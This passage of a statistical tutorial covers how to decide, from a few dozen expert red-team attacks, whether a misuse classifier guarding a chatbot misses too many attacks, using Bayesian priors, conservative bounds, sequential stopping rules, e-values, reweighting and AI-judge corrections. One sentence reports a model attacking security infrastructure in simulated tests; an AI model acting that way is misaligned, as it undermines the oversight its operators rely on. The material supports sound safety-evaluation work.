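| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.996 | 0.961 |
| Earlier model's results at half weight | at least 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 8) | 0.963 | 0.880 |

The third row supposes that experts also made 80 attacks on an earlier model behind the same classifier, which missed 2 of them at a threshold of 0.2. (At 0.1 it can't have missed more than those two.)

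A threshold of 0.1 passes with all four priors, but 0.2 passes with only two. A Beta(a, b) prior in effect adds a to the number of misses and b to the number of blocks, which makes a large difference when the data contain only one miss. If the classifier had missed 100 of 4,000 attacks, all four priors would give more than 0.999.

### Flat priors

The uniform prior puts half of its probability on miss rates above 50% and only 10% on rates within the limit, although it looks neutral. The sceptical prior puts 23% on rates within the limit, yet it ends up giving them the lower posterior probability. This happens because one miss in 40 attacks rules out rates above 50%, so the uniform prior's weight there doesn't affect the result. The sceptical prior puts 58% of its probability between 10% and 30%, compared with 20% for the uniform prior, and 40 attacks can't rule out the lower part of that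 range.

The Jeffreys prior is another standard "uninformative" prior. Statisticians like it because it gives the same answer whether they work with the miss rate or a transformation of it, such as its logarithm. It puts extra weight on rates close to 0 and 100%, which is enough to reverse the previous decision and approve a threshold of 0.2.

The uniform prior did well in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, but in the basic test they had drawn the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, so the prior was exactly right. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, argues that a uniform prior is often hard to defend because evaluators usually know something about how a model will perform. Evaluators of a misuse classifier certainly do, since nobody would plan to release one they thought was as likely to miss 90% of attacks as 5%.

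### Borrowing from an earlier model

The simplest way to use earlier results is to count each old run as a fraction w of a new one. If the classifier missed k₀ of n₀ earlier attacks, the prior becomes

Beta(1 + w k₀, 1 + w(n₀ − k₀))

With 2 misses in 80 and w = ½, the prior is Beta(2, 40). The new attacks add one miss and 39 blocks, giving a posterior of Beta(3, 79) and a probability of 0.990.

The data do not determine the weight, and a weight as small as w = 0.1 is enough to change the decision, because the 80 old attacks then count as eight new ones and bring the probability to 0.951. Borrowing also makes a bad threshold more likely to pass. With the uniform prior, a threshold must have no misses in 40 to reach 95%, and one with a true miss rate just above 10% would do so 1.5% of the time. With the half-weight prior, up to two misses are allowed, and the same threshold would pass 22% of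 the time.

The old and new miss rates are both 2.5%, but this is weak grounds for combining them, because a sample this small can reveal only a very large change between models. Even four misses in the new 40 would not have differed significantly from 2 in 80 by Fisher's exact test.

### When not to borrow

The earlier results are relevant only if the new model, the classifier and the attackers are similar to the old ones. A more capable model may write harmful answers in forms the classifier wasn't trained on, or help attackers disguise their requests. Successive models can also differ greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent attacks on security infrastructure in OpenAI's simulated tests would have been a poor prior for Astra, which made none, though it would have erred on the side of caution.

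Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, make a similar distinction for self-driving cars. They treat the failure rate as constant through small updates. After a new software architecture or a thorough retraining, they give the new version its own unknown rate and require explicit beliefs about how that rate relates to the old one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that reliability may not improve steadily from one version to the next, so each needs some road testing of its own.

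For a chatbot, the developer should give earlier favourable results no weight after the model crosses a capability threshold, the classifier changes substantially, or attackers gain new tools. Unfavourable results are worth keeping even after a repair, because the repair may not have worked. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an example from Littlewood and Wright. An assessor with a uniform prior wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the program fails once and the assessor starts again after the repair, 4,602 clean demands are enough. If the assessor keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing, the total rises to 9,229.

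### Pooling across tasks and models

With several earlier models, or several groups of attacks, the developer can estimate how much to borrow instead of guessing a weight. A hierarchical model assumes that the groups have different miss rates, all drawn from a common distribution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, write this distribution as

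Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

where μ is the average rate across groups and ν says how closely the groups cluster around it. (They model success rates, but the formula works equally well for misses.) For given μ and ν, a group with k misses in n attacks has an estimated miss rate of

(μν + k) / (ν + n)

Suppose eight experts each wrote five of the 40 attacks, and at a threshold of 0.2 one expert had one success in five while the others had none. With μ = 2.5% and ν = 20, the estimate for the successful expert is 6% instead of 20%, and for each of the others it is 2% instead of zero. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the average shrinkage, or partial pooling. The larger ν is, the further each estimate moves from the expert's own results toward the average.

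In the same formula, the half-weight prior, Beta(2, 40), has μ = 4.8% and ν = 42, which implies that miss rates vary between models with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A reviewer can discuss that standard deviation more easily than an abstract weight. The formula also shows that the earlier models can't contribute more than ν runs' worth of evidence about the next one, however thoroughly the developer tested them. But a single earlier model gives no information about how much models vary, so the developer needs several to estimate ν from the data.

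Luettgau and colleagues built a software package for hierarchical models and recommend these models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the coding and reasoning success rates. Neither overall estimate is right for every purpose, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues instead weight each kind of task by how often they expect users to bring it.

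These demonstrations had far more data than a typical expert red-team. Even the one that Luettgau and colleagues describe as low in data had 11,650 observations in total, with about ten repeats per task and model. Hierarchical models need priors too, and with less data those priors have more influence on the results. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior puts the difference between the two domains at roughly 0.1 on the logit scale. Around a miss rate of 10%, a shift of 0.1 either way covers only 9.1% to 10.9%. Thousands of questions easily outweighed that prior, but five attacks per expert would not. The model would then estimate that all eight experts were about equally good, mostly because of the prior.

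*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. This stability is encouraging, but a strong prior can make even wrong estimates stable.

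### Asking experts

When there are no comparable earlier results, the prior has to come from people. In a Delphi process, experts give estimates separately, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports results from one such process with human experts and another with language models instead.

An expert can specify a Beta distribution by answering two questions, without having to name the distribution. For example, someone who thinks the miss rate is equally likely to be above or below 18%, and has a 10% chance of exceeding 37%, has in effect chosen the sceptical Beta(2, 8).

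If experts disagree, the developer can give each view a share of the prior. Suppose half of a panel accepts the half-weight prior and the other half is sceptical. At a threshold of 0.2, the two priors separately give 0.990 and 0.880, but the combined prior gives 0.972 rather than the midpoint of 0.935. One miss in 40 was about five times as probable under the half-weight prior as under the sceptical one, so Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the half-weight prior.

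Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, write that it is difficult to obtain even one or two points of an expert's prior distribution, let alone all of it. When Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was being licensed in the early 1990s, they report, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the reactor's shutdown software. The regulators settled for 1 in 1,000. Extensive tests later supported that figure, but it was never clear how confident the assessors had been in it.

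### The least favourable prior

Forcing an expert to specify a complete prior adds assumptions the expert doesn't hold, and Zhao and colleagues warn that these can determine the answer when failures are few. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by having the assessor state only the beliefs he or she can defend. Many complete priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method reports the worst result that any of these priors gives.

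Bishop and colleagues start with a single belief, that the failure probability is at most y with probability 1 − x. The assessor says nothing about where in each range the probability lies. In the worst case, all of the 1 − x sits exactly at y, and the remaining x sits at certain failure. The expected failure probability is therefore at most

(1 − x)y + x

Suppose the developer is 80% sure that the miss rate at a threshold of 0.1 is no more than 5%. The expected miss rate could then be as high as 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1, or 24%, because the remaining 20% of the probability could fall on a miss rate of 100%. Bishop and colleagues had met engineers who argued that if they were 99% sure a failure probability was below 1 in 100,000, they could safely treat it as 1 in 1,000. By the same calculation, the expected failure probability could be just over 1 in 100.

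Clean runs improve this figure quickly, because a classifier that misses everything would not block 40 attacks in a row. After 40 blocked attacks, the worst case for the expected miss rate falls from 24% to 5.2%. Strigini (2023) makes the general point that even if a system is one of the few whose assessment was wrong, a long record of safe operation shows that it can't be very bad.

The decision-maker in the worked example needs the probability that the miss rate is within the limit. Zhao and colleagues derive the worst case for this too. Let g be the developer's goal for the miss rate, c the prior probability that the classifier meets it, and α the risk limit. After a clean test, the least favourable prior puts c exactly at g, where 40 blocked attacks are less probable than at any lower rate. It puts the rest just above α, where a clean test is as probable as it can be for a classifier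 that breaks the limit. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ ≤ α | no misses in n) ≥ c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − α)ⁿ]

With c = 80%, g = 5%, α = 10% and 40 clean attacks, the bound is 0.972, so a threshold of 0.1 passes. With c = 50%, the bound is 0.897 and the threshold fails. The lowest c that passes is 69%, so people need to agree only on whether the evidence before the test justified 69% confidence in a miss rate of 5% or less, not on a whole prior. A developer who can justify 90% confidence needs 14 clean attacks to pass, compared with 29 at 80% and 55 at 50%.

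The calculation is the same as Kaur's comparison between a 5% and a 10% miss rate. Here, the goal and the limit determine the two rates, and the bound holds for every prior consistent with the stated belief.

After a single miss, the same 80% belief gives a bound of zero at a threshold of 0.2, because the least favourable prior now puts the 80% at a miss rate of exactly zero, which the miss rules out. To get a useful answer, the developer must also defend a minimum miss rate. If everyone agrees that no classifier misses fewer than 1% of expert attacks, the bound is 0.943, just short of 95%, but it falls to 0.70 if they agree only on 0.1%. Salako and Muhammad find the same when predicting future performance. If the assessor states too few beliefs, one failure gives a bound of zero, however many successes the system has had. In response to the criticism that this is too cautious, they argue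 that the bound merely shows which unfavourable possibilities the assessor has given no reason to exclude.

They also measure how much the shape of an ordinary prior affects the result. The claim about 46 future demands required 4,602 clean demands under the uniform prior. It required 46,861 under a conservative prior that assigned the same probabilities to three ranges but was otherwise as unfavourable as possible. In the worked example, the uniform prior gives a 5% probability to miss rates up to 5%. Someone who held only that belief could claim a confidence of just 0.31 after 40 clean attacks, compared with 0.987 under the full uniform prior.

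No prior is conservative for every question. After 40 clean attacks, the prior that gives the highest expected miss rate puts the doubtful 20% at a rate of about 7.5%, which is within the limit. Using that prior to calculate the probability of meeting the limit would therefore give 100%, so the developer has to find the least favourable prior separately for each claim. The method also doesn't protect against a wrong model of the runs. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change conservative results considerably.

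### Choosing the prior that passes

A developer who wants to release at 0.2 can easily find a respectable-sounding prior that allows it, such as the Jeffreys prior or one based on earlier results at a tenth of their weight. Partly for such reasons, many statisticians avoid priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a tool for small evaluations, uses frequentist methods, although it acknowledges that Bayesian ones have advantages in small studies. But a developer who avoids priors may still be tempted to adjust the analysis to allow release, for example by lowering the required confidence to 90% after seeing the count.

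Luettgau and colleagues answer that a prior is at least visible, so other people can criticise it. They recommend a prior predictive check, which simulates test results from the prior before using any real ones. With the uniform prior, about half the simulations produce more than 20 misses in 40 attacks. The sceptical prior produces eight misses on average, and the half-weight prior about two. A reviewer who has seen other classifiers tested can judge which of these is realistic.

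Writing down the prior before the test prevents the developer from fitting it to the count, but doesn't remove the developer's optimism. In this example, the developer would also already know about the 2 misses in 80 when choosing how much weight to give them. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which assessments made before operation were badly wrong. A prior should therefore allow some probability that the developer's assessment is wrong.

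Another answer is to report results for a range of priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let each parameter of the prior vary within an interval and report the highest and lowest posteriors. In their example, a coin lands heads 3 times in 10. If each parameter of a Beta prior can be anywhere from 1 to 3, the posterior mean lies between 0.29 and 0.43. (The paper gives 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the most extreme combinations.) Salako and Muhammad distinguish robust analysis, which checks whether the range is narrow, from conservative analysis, which checks whether its worst end is acceptable. With the four priors in the table, a threshold of 0.2 gives 0.880 to 0.990 and fails the conservative test, while a threshold of 0.1 gives a minimum of 0.963 and passes.

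The developer still chooses which priors go into the range, so it is useful to report how sceptical a prior must be to reverse the decision. The sceptical prior expects a miss rate of 20% and carries the weight of ten runs. A threshold of 0.1 passes under this moderately sceptical prior. With the same expected rate but the weight of 12 runs, the prior would give 0.947 at 0.1, and even that threshold would fail.

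The most direct safeguard is to have a reviewer who gains nothing from the release choose the prior before testing. This takes almost no extra work, because the developer only has to publish the counts, from which the reviewer can compute a posterior in seconds. The reviewer may be too cautious, since people are more likely to blame a regulator for a harmful release than for a needless delay. But the developer can see the prior in advance and work out how many clean attacks it will require. The sceptical Beta(2, 8) prior requires 37 for 95% confidence.

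## Choosing the next run and deciding when to stop

Once a reviewer has fixed the prior, the developer can update the posterior after every attack instead of waiting for all forty. The developer can then stop early if the result is clear, or add a few runs if it is close. However, some of the guarantees described earlier don't hold when the results determine when to stop, because they require the number of runs to be fixed in advance.

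### Approve, reject or continue

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) sets out a stopping rule and applies it to AI controllers that land a simulated aircraft. After each landing, the tester updates the probability that the controller's true share of safe landings meets the requirement (the posterior approval probability). The tester approves the controller if this probability reaches an upper cut-off, rejects it if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise runs another landing.

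Jiang and Yang required 95% safe landings, started from a uniform prior, and set the cut-offs at 0.95 and 0.05. They allowed no decision before 30 landings and ran at most 100. Each landing had random starting conditions and disturbances, and counted as safe only if the position, speeds, pitch and contact of both legs were within tolerance. They tested twelve controllers, saved at different stages of training.

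The rule rejected nine of the twelve controllers after 30 to 32 landings, approved one, and left two undecided after 100. The twelve tests took 548 landings instead of 1,200. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely 95.7% of the time. A tester who looked only at that rate would have approved it, but its posterior approval probability was 0.57.

The rejections show how quickly a bad system can be ruled out, since four failures in 30 landings are enough with these cut-offs. The approval is less reliable evidence. Jiang and Yang report it at landing 74, but their stated prior and cut-offs would approve a controller after 58 landings without a failure or 92 with one, and never at 74. They also did not repeat the simulation to measure how often the rule is wrong, but this can be calculated from their settings. A controller with a success rate just below the required 95% would be approved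 in 7.8% of tests. One with a true rate of 97% would be approved in only 28%, and one with 99% in 79%. Most controllers slightly above the required rate would therefore finish the test without a decision.

The rule is easy to apply to AI evaluations, but its assumptions may not hold there. A simulator draws new, independent conditions each time, while experts learn from their earlier attacks. If the attacks improve during a test, a developer who stops early has measured only the weaker ones.

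### Applying the rule to the worked example

With a uniform prior and a 10% limit on misses, 28 clean runs meet a 95% requirement, as do 45 runs with one miss or 60 with two. The table applies Jiang and Yang's cut-offs to the 40 attacks. The last two columns give the number of further attacks that would lead to approval if the classifier blocked them all, and the posterior probability that it would block them all.

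| Threshold | Probability of being within the limit | Decision | Further clean attacks needed | Chance of blocking them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.987 | approve | none | – |
| 0.2 | 0.926 | continue | 5 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 0.791 | continue | 20 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.392 | continue | 48 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | reject | – | – |

The 79% comes from the posterior for 0.2, which is Beta(2, 40). The chance that the classifier blocks the next attack is 40/42. If it does, the chance that it blocks the one after is 41/43, and so on. Multiplying the first five fractions gives (40 × 41)/(45 × 46), or 0.79.

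### What a further run is worth

Running one more attack has no value for this developer. Even if the classifier blocked it, the probability for 0.2 would rise only to 0.932, which is still too low, so the threshold would stay at 0.1. A rule based only on the value of the next run would therefore stop testing here, so the developer has to value the five attacks together.

The test takes ten expert-days, and success would cut the false-block rate from 8% to 3%. With a 0.79 probability of success, the expected saving is 0.79 × 5 percentage points, or about 4 false blocks in every 100 harmless exchanges. Suppose an expert-day costs $1,000 and a false block costs 10 cents in lost business. The test then pays for itself after about 2.5 million harmless exchanges, or 25 days for a chatbot that handles 100,000 a day.

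This calculation leaves out the extra attacks that get through at the looser threshold. After five more blocks, the posterior mean of the miss rate would be 4.3% at a threshold of 0.2 and 2.1% at 0.1. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack and a miss is as bad as 5,000 false blocks, as assumed earlier, the break-even point rises to 3.2 million exchanges. The test is still worth running for any widely used product.

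The developer is unlikely to lose its existing approval because of the five attacks. If one got through at 0.1, the developer would still pass with one miss in 45. It would fail with two misses, but the posterior probability of that is about 1%.

If the first new attack gets through at 0.2, the developer should probably give up on that threshold. Approval would then require 19 more attacks with none getting through, which would take 38 expert-days and have a 32% chance of success. At the same prices, and again ignoring extra misses, these runs would recover their cost only after 24 million exchanges.

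The case for running more attacks after a success is also weak. Suppose all five attacks are blocked at 0.3 as well. Blocking another fifteen at 0.3 would justify using that threshold, which saves another 1.5% of harmless exchanges. Those fifteen attacks would take 30 expert-days, with a 42% chance that all of them are blocked. The expected saving per expert-day is about a nineteenth of what the first five attacks offered.

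### Why repeated looking breaks ordinary p-values

Suppose a developer checks the result after every attack and stops as soon as it is good enough. If the single miss at 0.2 was among the last 12 of the 40 attacks, this developer would have approved 0.2 after the 28th attack and never seen the miss.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) explains that a p-value limits the rate of wrong approvals only at a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra check gives an unsafe threshold another chance to pass by luck, and a tester who never stops will almost certainly see the p-value fall below 5% at some point. If the true miss rate is 10%, a developer who computes the exact p-value after every attack, up to 100 attacks, will approve the threshold 11.5% of the time instead of 5%.

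The simplest repair is to plan the second look. Before the first attack, the developer writes down that it will approve 0.2 if there are no misses in 40, run exactly six more attacks if there is one, and approve if all six are blocked. At a true miss rate of 10%, the chance of approval is

0.9⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁹ × 0.9⁶ = 0.0497

which is just within 5%. The plan takes six further attacks instead of the posterior's five, so it costs two more expert-days. With only five, the error rate would be 5.4%.

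### E-values and adaptive learn-then-test

A developer who can't say in advance when it will look needs a different measure of evidence. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) introduces the idea with a roulette wheel: if a gambler can make money on average by playing, the wheel is not fair. Here the gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the miss rate is above the limit α. Each attack multiplies the money by

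1 + μ(α − L)

where L is 1 for a miss and 0 for a block, and μ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/(1 − α). With α at 10% and μ at 0.83, a block multiplies the money by 1.083 and a miss by 0.25.

If the true miss rate is at or above 10%, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit no matter when he stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check the amount after every attack and approve the threshold when it reaches $20, while keeping the chance of a wrong approval within 5%. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value and the sequence of amounts an e-process.

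The size of the bet can depend on earlier attacks but not on the one about to be scored. A bet of 0.83 suits a developer who expected a miss rate of 2.5% before testing, because the multipliers are then the likelihood ratios, 0.975/0.9 for a clean run and 0.025/0.1 for a miss. With a larger bet, the running total grows faster on clean runs but falls further on a miss. With a bet close to the maximum, 29 clean attacks are enough, but a single miss loses nearly all of the total.

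With the bet at 0.83, a threshold of 0.1 passes at the 38th clean attack. At 0.2, 39 blocks and one miss leave $5.67, and reaching $20 takes 16 more clean attacks. (If the miss had been the 39th or 40th attack, the gambler would have reached $20 before it.)

| Rule for approving 0.2 | Further clean attacks | Expert-days | Chance of blocking them all | Chance of approving a true miss rate of 10% |
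|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of 95%, checked after every attack up to 100 | 5 | 10 | 79% | 12.4% |
| Second stage planned in advance | 6 | 12 | 76% | just under 5% |
| E-process with a bet of 0.83 | 16 | 32 | 51% | at most 5%, whenever testing stops |

The planned second stage is clearly the best choice when there is one threshold and one likely extension. It is also a special case of the same mathematics, since *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) proves that every two-stage design of this kind amounts to multiplying two e-values. Being able to stop at any time is worth the tradeoff when nobody can foresee how the test will go, or when there are many settings to compare.

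Adaptive learn-then-test, which Farzaneh and Simeone credit to a 2024 paper by Zecchin and colleagues, handles the case of many settings. The tester keeps a separate e-process for each one. In every round, the tester

1. picks which settings to test, usually the unapproved one with the most money so far, but sometimes one at random;
2. runs the test and updates the money for those settings;
3. applies a correction for multiple tests and approves any setting that passes;
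4. stops if enough settings have passed or the budget has run out.

The choice in step 1 affects only how fast good settings emerge, and even a poor choice leaves the error guarantee intact.

Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on 20 configurations of a program that schedules wireless traffic, with up to 2,000 simulated episodes and a 10% error level. They compared the adaptive version with one that picks configurations at random. Under a strict guarantee against approving any unreliable configuration, the adaptive version took about 335 episodes to find half as many reliable configurations as the random one found in all 2,000. Under a looser guarantee, which limits the expected share of unreliable configurations among those approved, it took about 150.

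Step 1 doesn't help in the worked example, because every attack already tests all five thresholds. Five lockout limits would need separate attacks, so an adaptive tester could drop the hopeless ones early, but the Bonferroni correction would still require at least 44 clean attacks at one limit.

### What the Bayesian position protects

Many Bayesians think checking results repeatedly is a problem only for p-values. The posterior after one miss in 45 attacks is Beta(2, 45), whether the developer planned 45 attacks or stopped there because the result had just become favourable. The reason for stopping doesn't change how probable the observed results are under any given miss rate, so it doesn't affect the posterior.

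This argument does guarantee that at least 95% of approvals would be correct under any stopping rule, if the true miss rates of all the classifiers that developers test were distributed as the prior assumes. The 12.4% in the table doesn't contradict this, because it applies to classifiers with a miss rate of 10%, and under a uniform prior very few classifiers are that close to the limit.

But a regulator may care about classifiers near the limit in particular, because developers will tend to submit those rather than ones that miss half of all attacks. If every classifier that reached testing had a true miss rate of 12%, every approval would be wrong, even though each came with a 95% posterior probability that the classifier met the limit. Checking the results repeatedly makes such errors more frequent, and the posterior does not reflect the increase.

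The argument also requires that the decision to stop depend only on recorded results. If an expert mentions that the next attack looks very promising and the developer ends the test in response, the decision reflects information that the count leaves out. The count also leaves out information if the developer discards an attack as invalid because it succeeded.

### Where to spend the runs

The best choice for the next run depends on what the developer wants to learn. To find which settings are acceptable, the developer should test near the boundary of the acceptable region, as level-set estimation does. To learn how often and in what circumstances a system fails, it helps to test in circumstances that are common in use and where failures are likely.

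*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines these aims. Its main case is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. Two numbers describe each landing approach, the glide angle and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator produces the image from them. Each test shows only whether the network detected the runway.

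The method needs an operational model, p(x), which gives the relative frequency of each set of conditions x in real flights. For example, the glide angle has a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. A Gaussian process serves as the surrogate and predicts the probability of failure everywhere. In each round, the program chooses three tests:

- one where the surrogate is most uncertain, to look for unknown failures;
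- one on the predicted boundary between failure and success, where the predicted probability is near 50%;
- one drawn from the region where failure is predicted, with common conditions more likely to come up.

The first two choices initially favour conditions that are common in flight, but this preference fades over the rounds so that the search eventually covers the whole range. After each round, the program refits the surrogate with the three new results included. Thirty rounds take 90 tests. At the end, the program uses the surrogate to predict which conditions in a 500 × 500 grid would lead to failure, and adds up the operational probabilities of those conditions.

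Moss and colleagues compared the method with random sampling on artificial problems whose true failure probability they knew. They gave random sampling up to 252,500 tests, and on one problem it still produced no estimate. They report that their method was more accurate with orders of magnitude fewer tests, and that it was helping with the US certification of the AI components of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

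Ninety tests would take 180 expert-days in the worked example, so this method suits automated attacks better than expert ones. It also needs each attack described by a few numbers, such as its length and how heavily it is disguised. Two landing approaches with similar angles and distances look much the same to a camera, but two prompts of similar length can have very different effects. If failures don't vary smoothly with these numbers, the surrogate's predictions between tests are unreliable, and the final estimate depends on them.

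### Reweighting targeted runs

A tester who goes looking for failures will find more of them than ordinary use would produce, so the raw share of failures is no longer an estimate of the miss rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where p(x) is how often such a case occurs in use and q(x) is how often the tester chose it. The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the failures divided by the sum of all the weights.

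Suppose 80% of real attacks are plain requests and 20% are in code, and the classifier is weak on code. The developer makes ten plain attacks, all blocked, and 30 coded ones, of which six get through. The raw miss rate is 15%. Each plain attack has a weight of 0.8/0.25, or 3.2, and each coded one 0.2/0.75, or 0.27. The weighted miss rate is

(6 × 0.27)/(10 × 3.2 + 30 × 0.27) = 4%

Using the raw figure, the developer would have needlessly failed the classifier against a 10% limit. But the 4% is less certain than it would be from 40 representative attacks, because most real attacks are plain and only ten runs tested them. These 40 runs carry about as much information on the overall rate as 15 representative ones, by the usual formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). The targeted runs did teach the developer a lot about coded attacks, which it needs to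 know to repair the classifier. The correction also depends on the estimate that 80% of real attacks are plain, which may be a guess for a new product.

### Correcting cheap labels from an AI judge

Sometimes a program can send a thousand attacks overnight, but an expert has to read the answers and decide which of them would really help an attacker. Another AI model can judge the answers at almost no cost, but its mistakes don't average out, however many it reads.

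Prediction-powered inference uses a few expert labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, build it into risk-controlling prediction sets. The corrected rate is

(judge's rate on the N unlabelled results) + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the n labelled results)

Suppose the judge marks 6% of 1,000 attacks as successful. Experts label another 40 attacks, chosen at random, and find three successes. The judge marks two of those three as successful and no others. The corrected rate is 6% + (7.5% − 5%), or 8.5%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the judge's average error is included in both the 6% and the 5%, and subtracting one from the other cancels it.

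The judge's quality affects the precision of the corrected rate. The variance of that rate is the variance of the judge's labels divided by N, plus the variance of the disagreements divided by n. In this example the standard error, the typical size of the random error, falls from 4.2 percentage points with the 40 expert labels alone to 2.6 with the judge's labels added. In experiments on image classification with few labels, Einbinder and colleagues found that the correction made the chosen settings less cautious and more stable when the AI labels were reasonably accurate. They also proved that risk-controlling prediction sets remain valid even if the risk doesn't fall steadily as the setting gets stricter, provided the developer tests the settings in a fixed order, as in fixed-sequence testing.

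*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* measures the gain in numbers of labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge and the experts, n expert labels out of N results are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

With 40 labels among 1,000 results and ρ² = 0.4, the 40 labels are as informative as 65 would be without the judge. In the paper's simulations, the average gain at that correlation was a factor of about 1.5. The paper recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2.

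This standard is hard to meet when safety failures are rare. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 80% of the successful attacks but also flags 5% of the unsuccessful ones as successes. It agrees with the experts 94% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.33. A judge that called every attack unsuccessful would agree with them 95% of the time but give no information about which attacks succeeded.

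The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with humans. In one simulated case with strong bias, the judge's agreement with humans (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81, which many researchers would call "almost perfect", yet tests on its uncorrected yes-or-no labels reported a difference between two equal systems about 37% of the time. For graded scores, the risk of a false finding was usually highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90. In a partly synthetic demonstration, scores from a judge that favoured long answers showed no benefit from a change that made answers plainer and shorter. Correcting those scores with 15 human labels for each version showed an improvement of 1.43 points out of 25 (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

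The paper recommends collecting at least 30 expert labels per system, and never fewer than 15. The developer must choose the labelled items at random and not use them to improve the judge's instructions. If the judge and the experts agree on every labelled item, the formula treats the judge as perfect, much as the normal interval treats a classifier with no observed misses as flawless. The paper suggests adding two invented items on which the judge errs, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

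Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a way to combine the correction with e-values, which lets the tester stop requesting expert labels at any time. The corrected value of a single label can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so the gambler has to bet less, at most 1/(2 − α). With a 10% limit and no successful attacks, this raises the minimum number of expert labels from 29 to 59, even if the judge is perfect. A refined version adjusts how much it relies on the judge as labels come in. For a safeguard that rarely fails, a developer with only a few dozen expert labels may do better to test on those labels alone and use the judge to pick out answers for the experts to read.

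## When the runs do not represent deployment

At a threshold of 0.1, the classifier blocked all 40 expert attacks, and the posterior gives a probability of 0.987 that its miss rate is within the 10% limit. This probability accounts for sampling error, assuming the 40 attacks were drawn independently from one unchanging source. It does not account for similarities between the attacks, or for the chance that real attackers will do better than the testers or make far more attempts. It also assumes that the testers counted misses correctly and that the model behaved as it would in normal use. Any of these problems can matter more than sampling error.

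### Attacks from the same tester

Suppose eight testers made five attacks each. Testers have favourite methods, so if one of a tester's attacks fails, the other four are more likely to fail too. With a correlation ρ of 0.3 between attacks by the same tester, the earlier correction for grouped runs gives

40 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 18.2

The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would carry about as much information as the actual runs. Eighteen blocked attacks give a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 0.865, that the attack success rate is below 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 no longer meets a 95% requirement.

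This is only a heuristic, because the correction describes the variance of an observed rate. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, in which each tester's success rate comes from a Beta distribution, as in the hierarchical models described earlier. If the overall miss rate is μ and ν = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all five of a tester's attacks fail is the product of

1 − μν/(ν + i) for i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

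At a miss rate of 10%, the chance that all five of a tester's attacks fail is 73%, compared with 59% if the attacks were independent. The chance that all eight testers fail is then 8%, compared with 1.5% for 40 independent attacks. With a uniform prior on μ, the posterior probability of meeting the limit is about 92.5%. The heuristic was too pessimistic here, but the threshold still fails.

A test with no misses gives no information about ρ, so the developer has to estimate it at a looser threshold, where there are misses. If one tester made four of the seven successful attacks at a threshold of 0.5, and three others made one each, the standard estimate of ρ is about 0.35. With only eight testers, this estimate is very rough, and the correlation at a threshold of 0.1 may be different. If ρ were 0.1, the heuristic would give 0.956 and the threshold would pass, so the decision depends on ρ,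 which the data barely determine.

Extra attacks by the same people add little information. Under the usual correction, 80 attacks count as about 22 independent ones if eight testers made them, and 36 if sixteen did. A developer with more expert-days available should therefore look for new testers first.

### Attackers who differ from the testers

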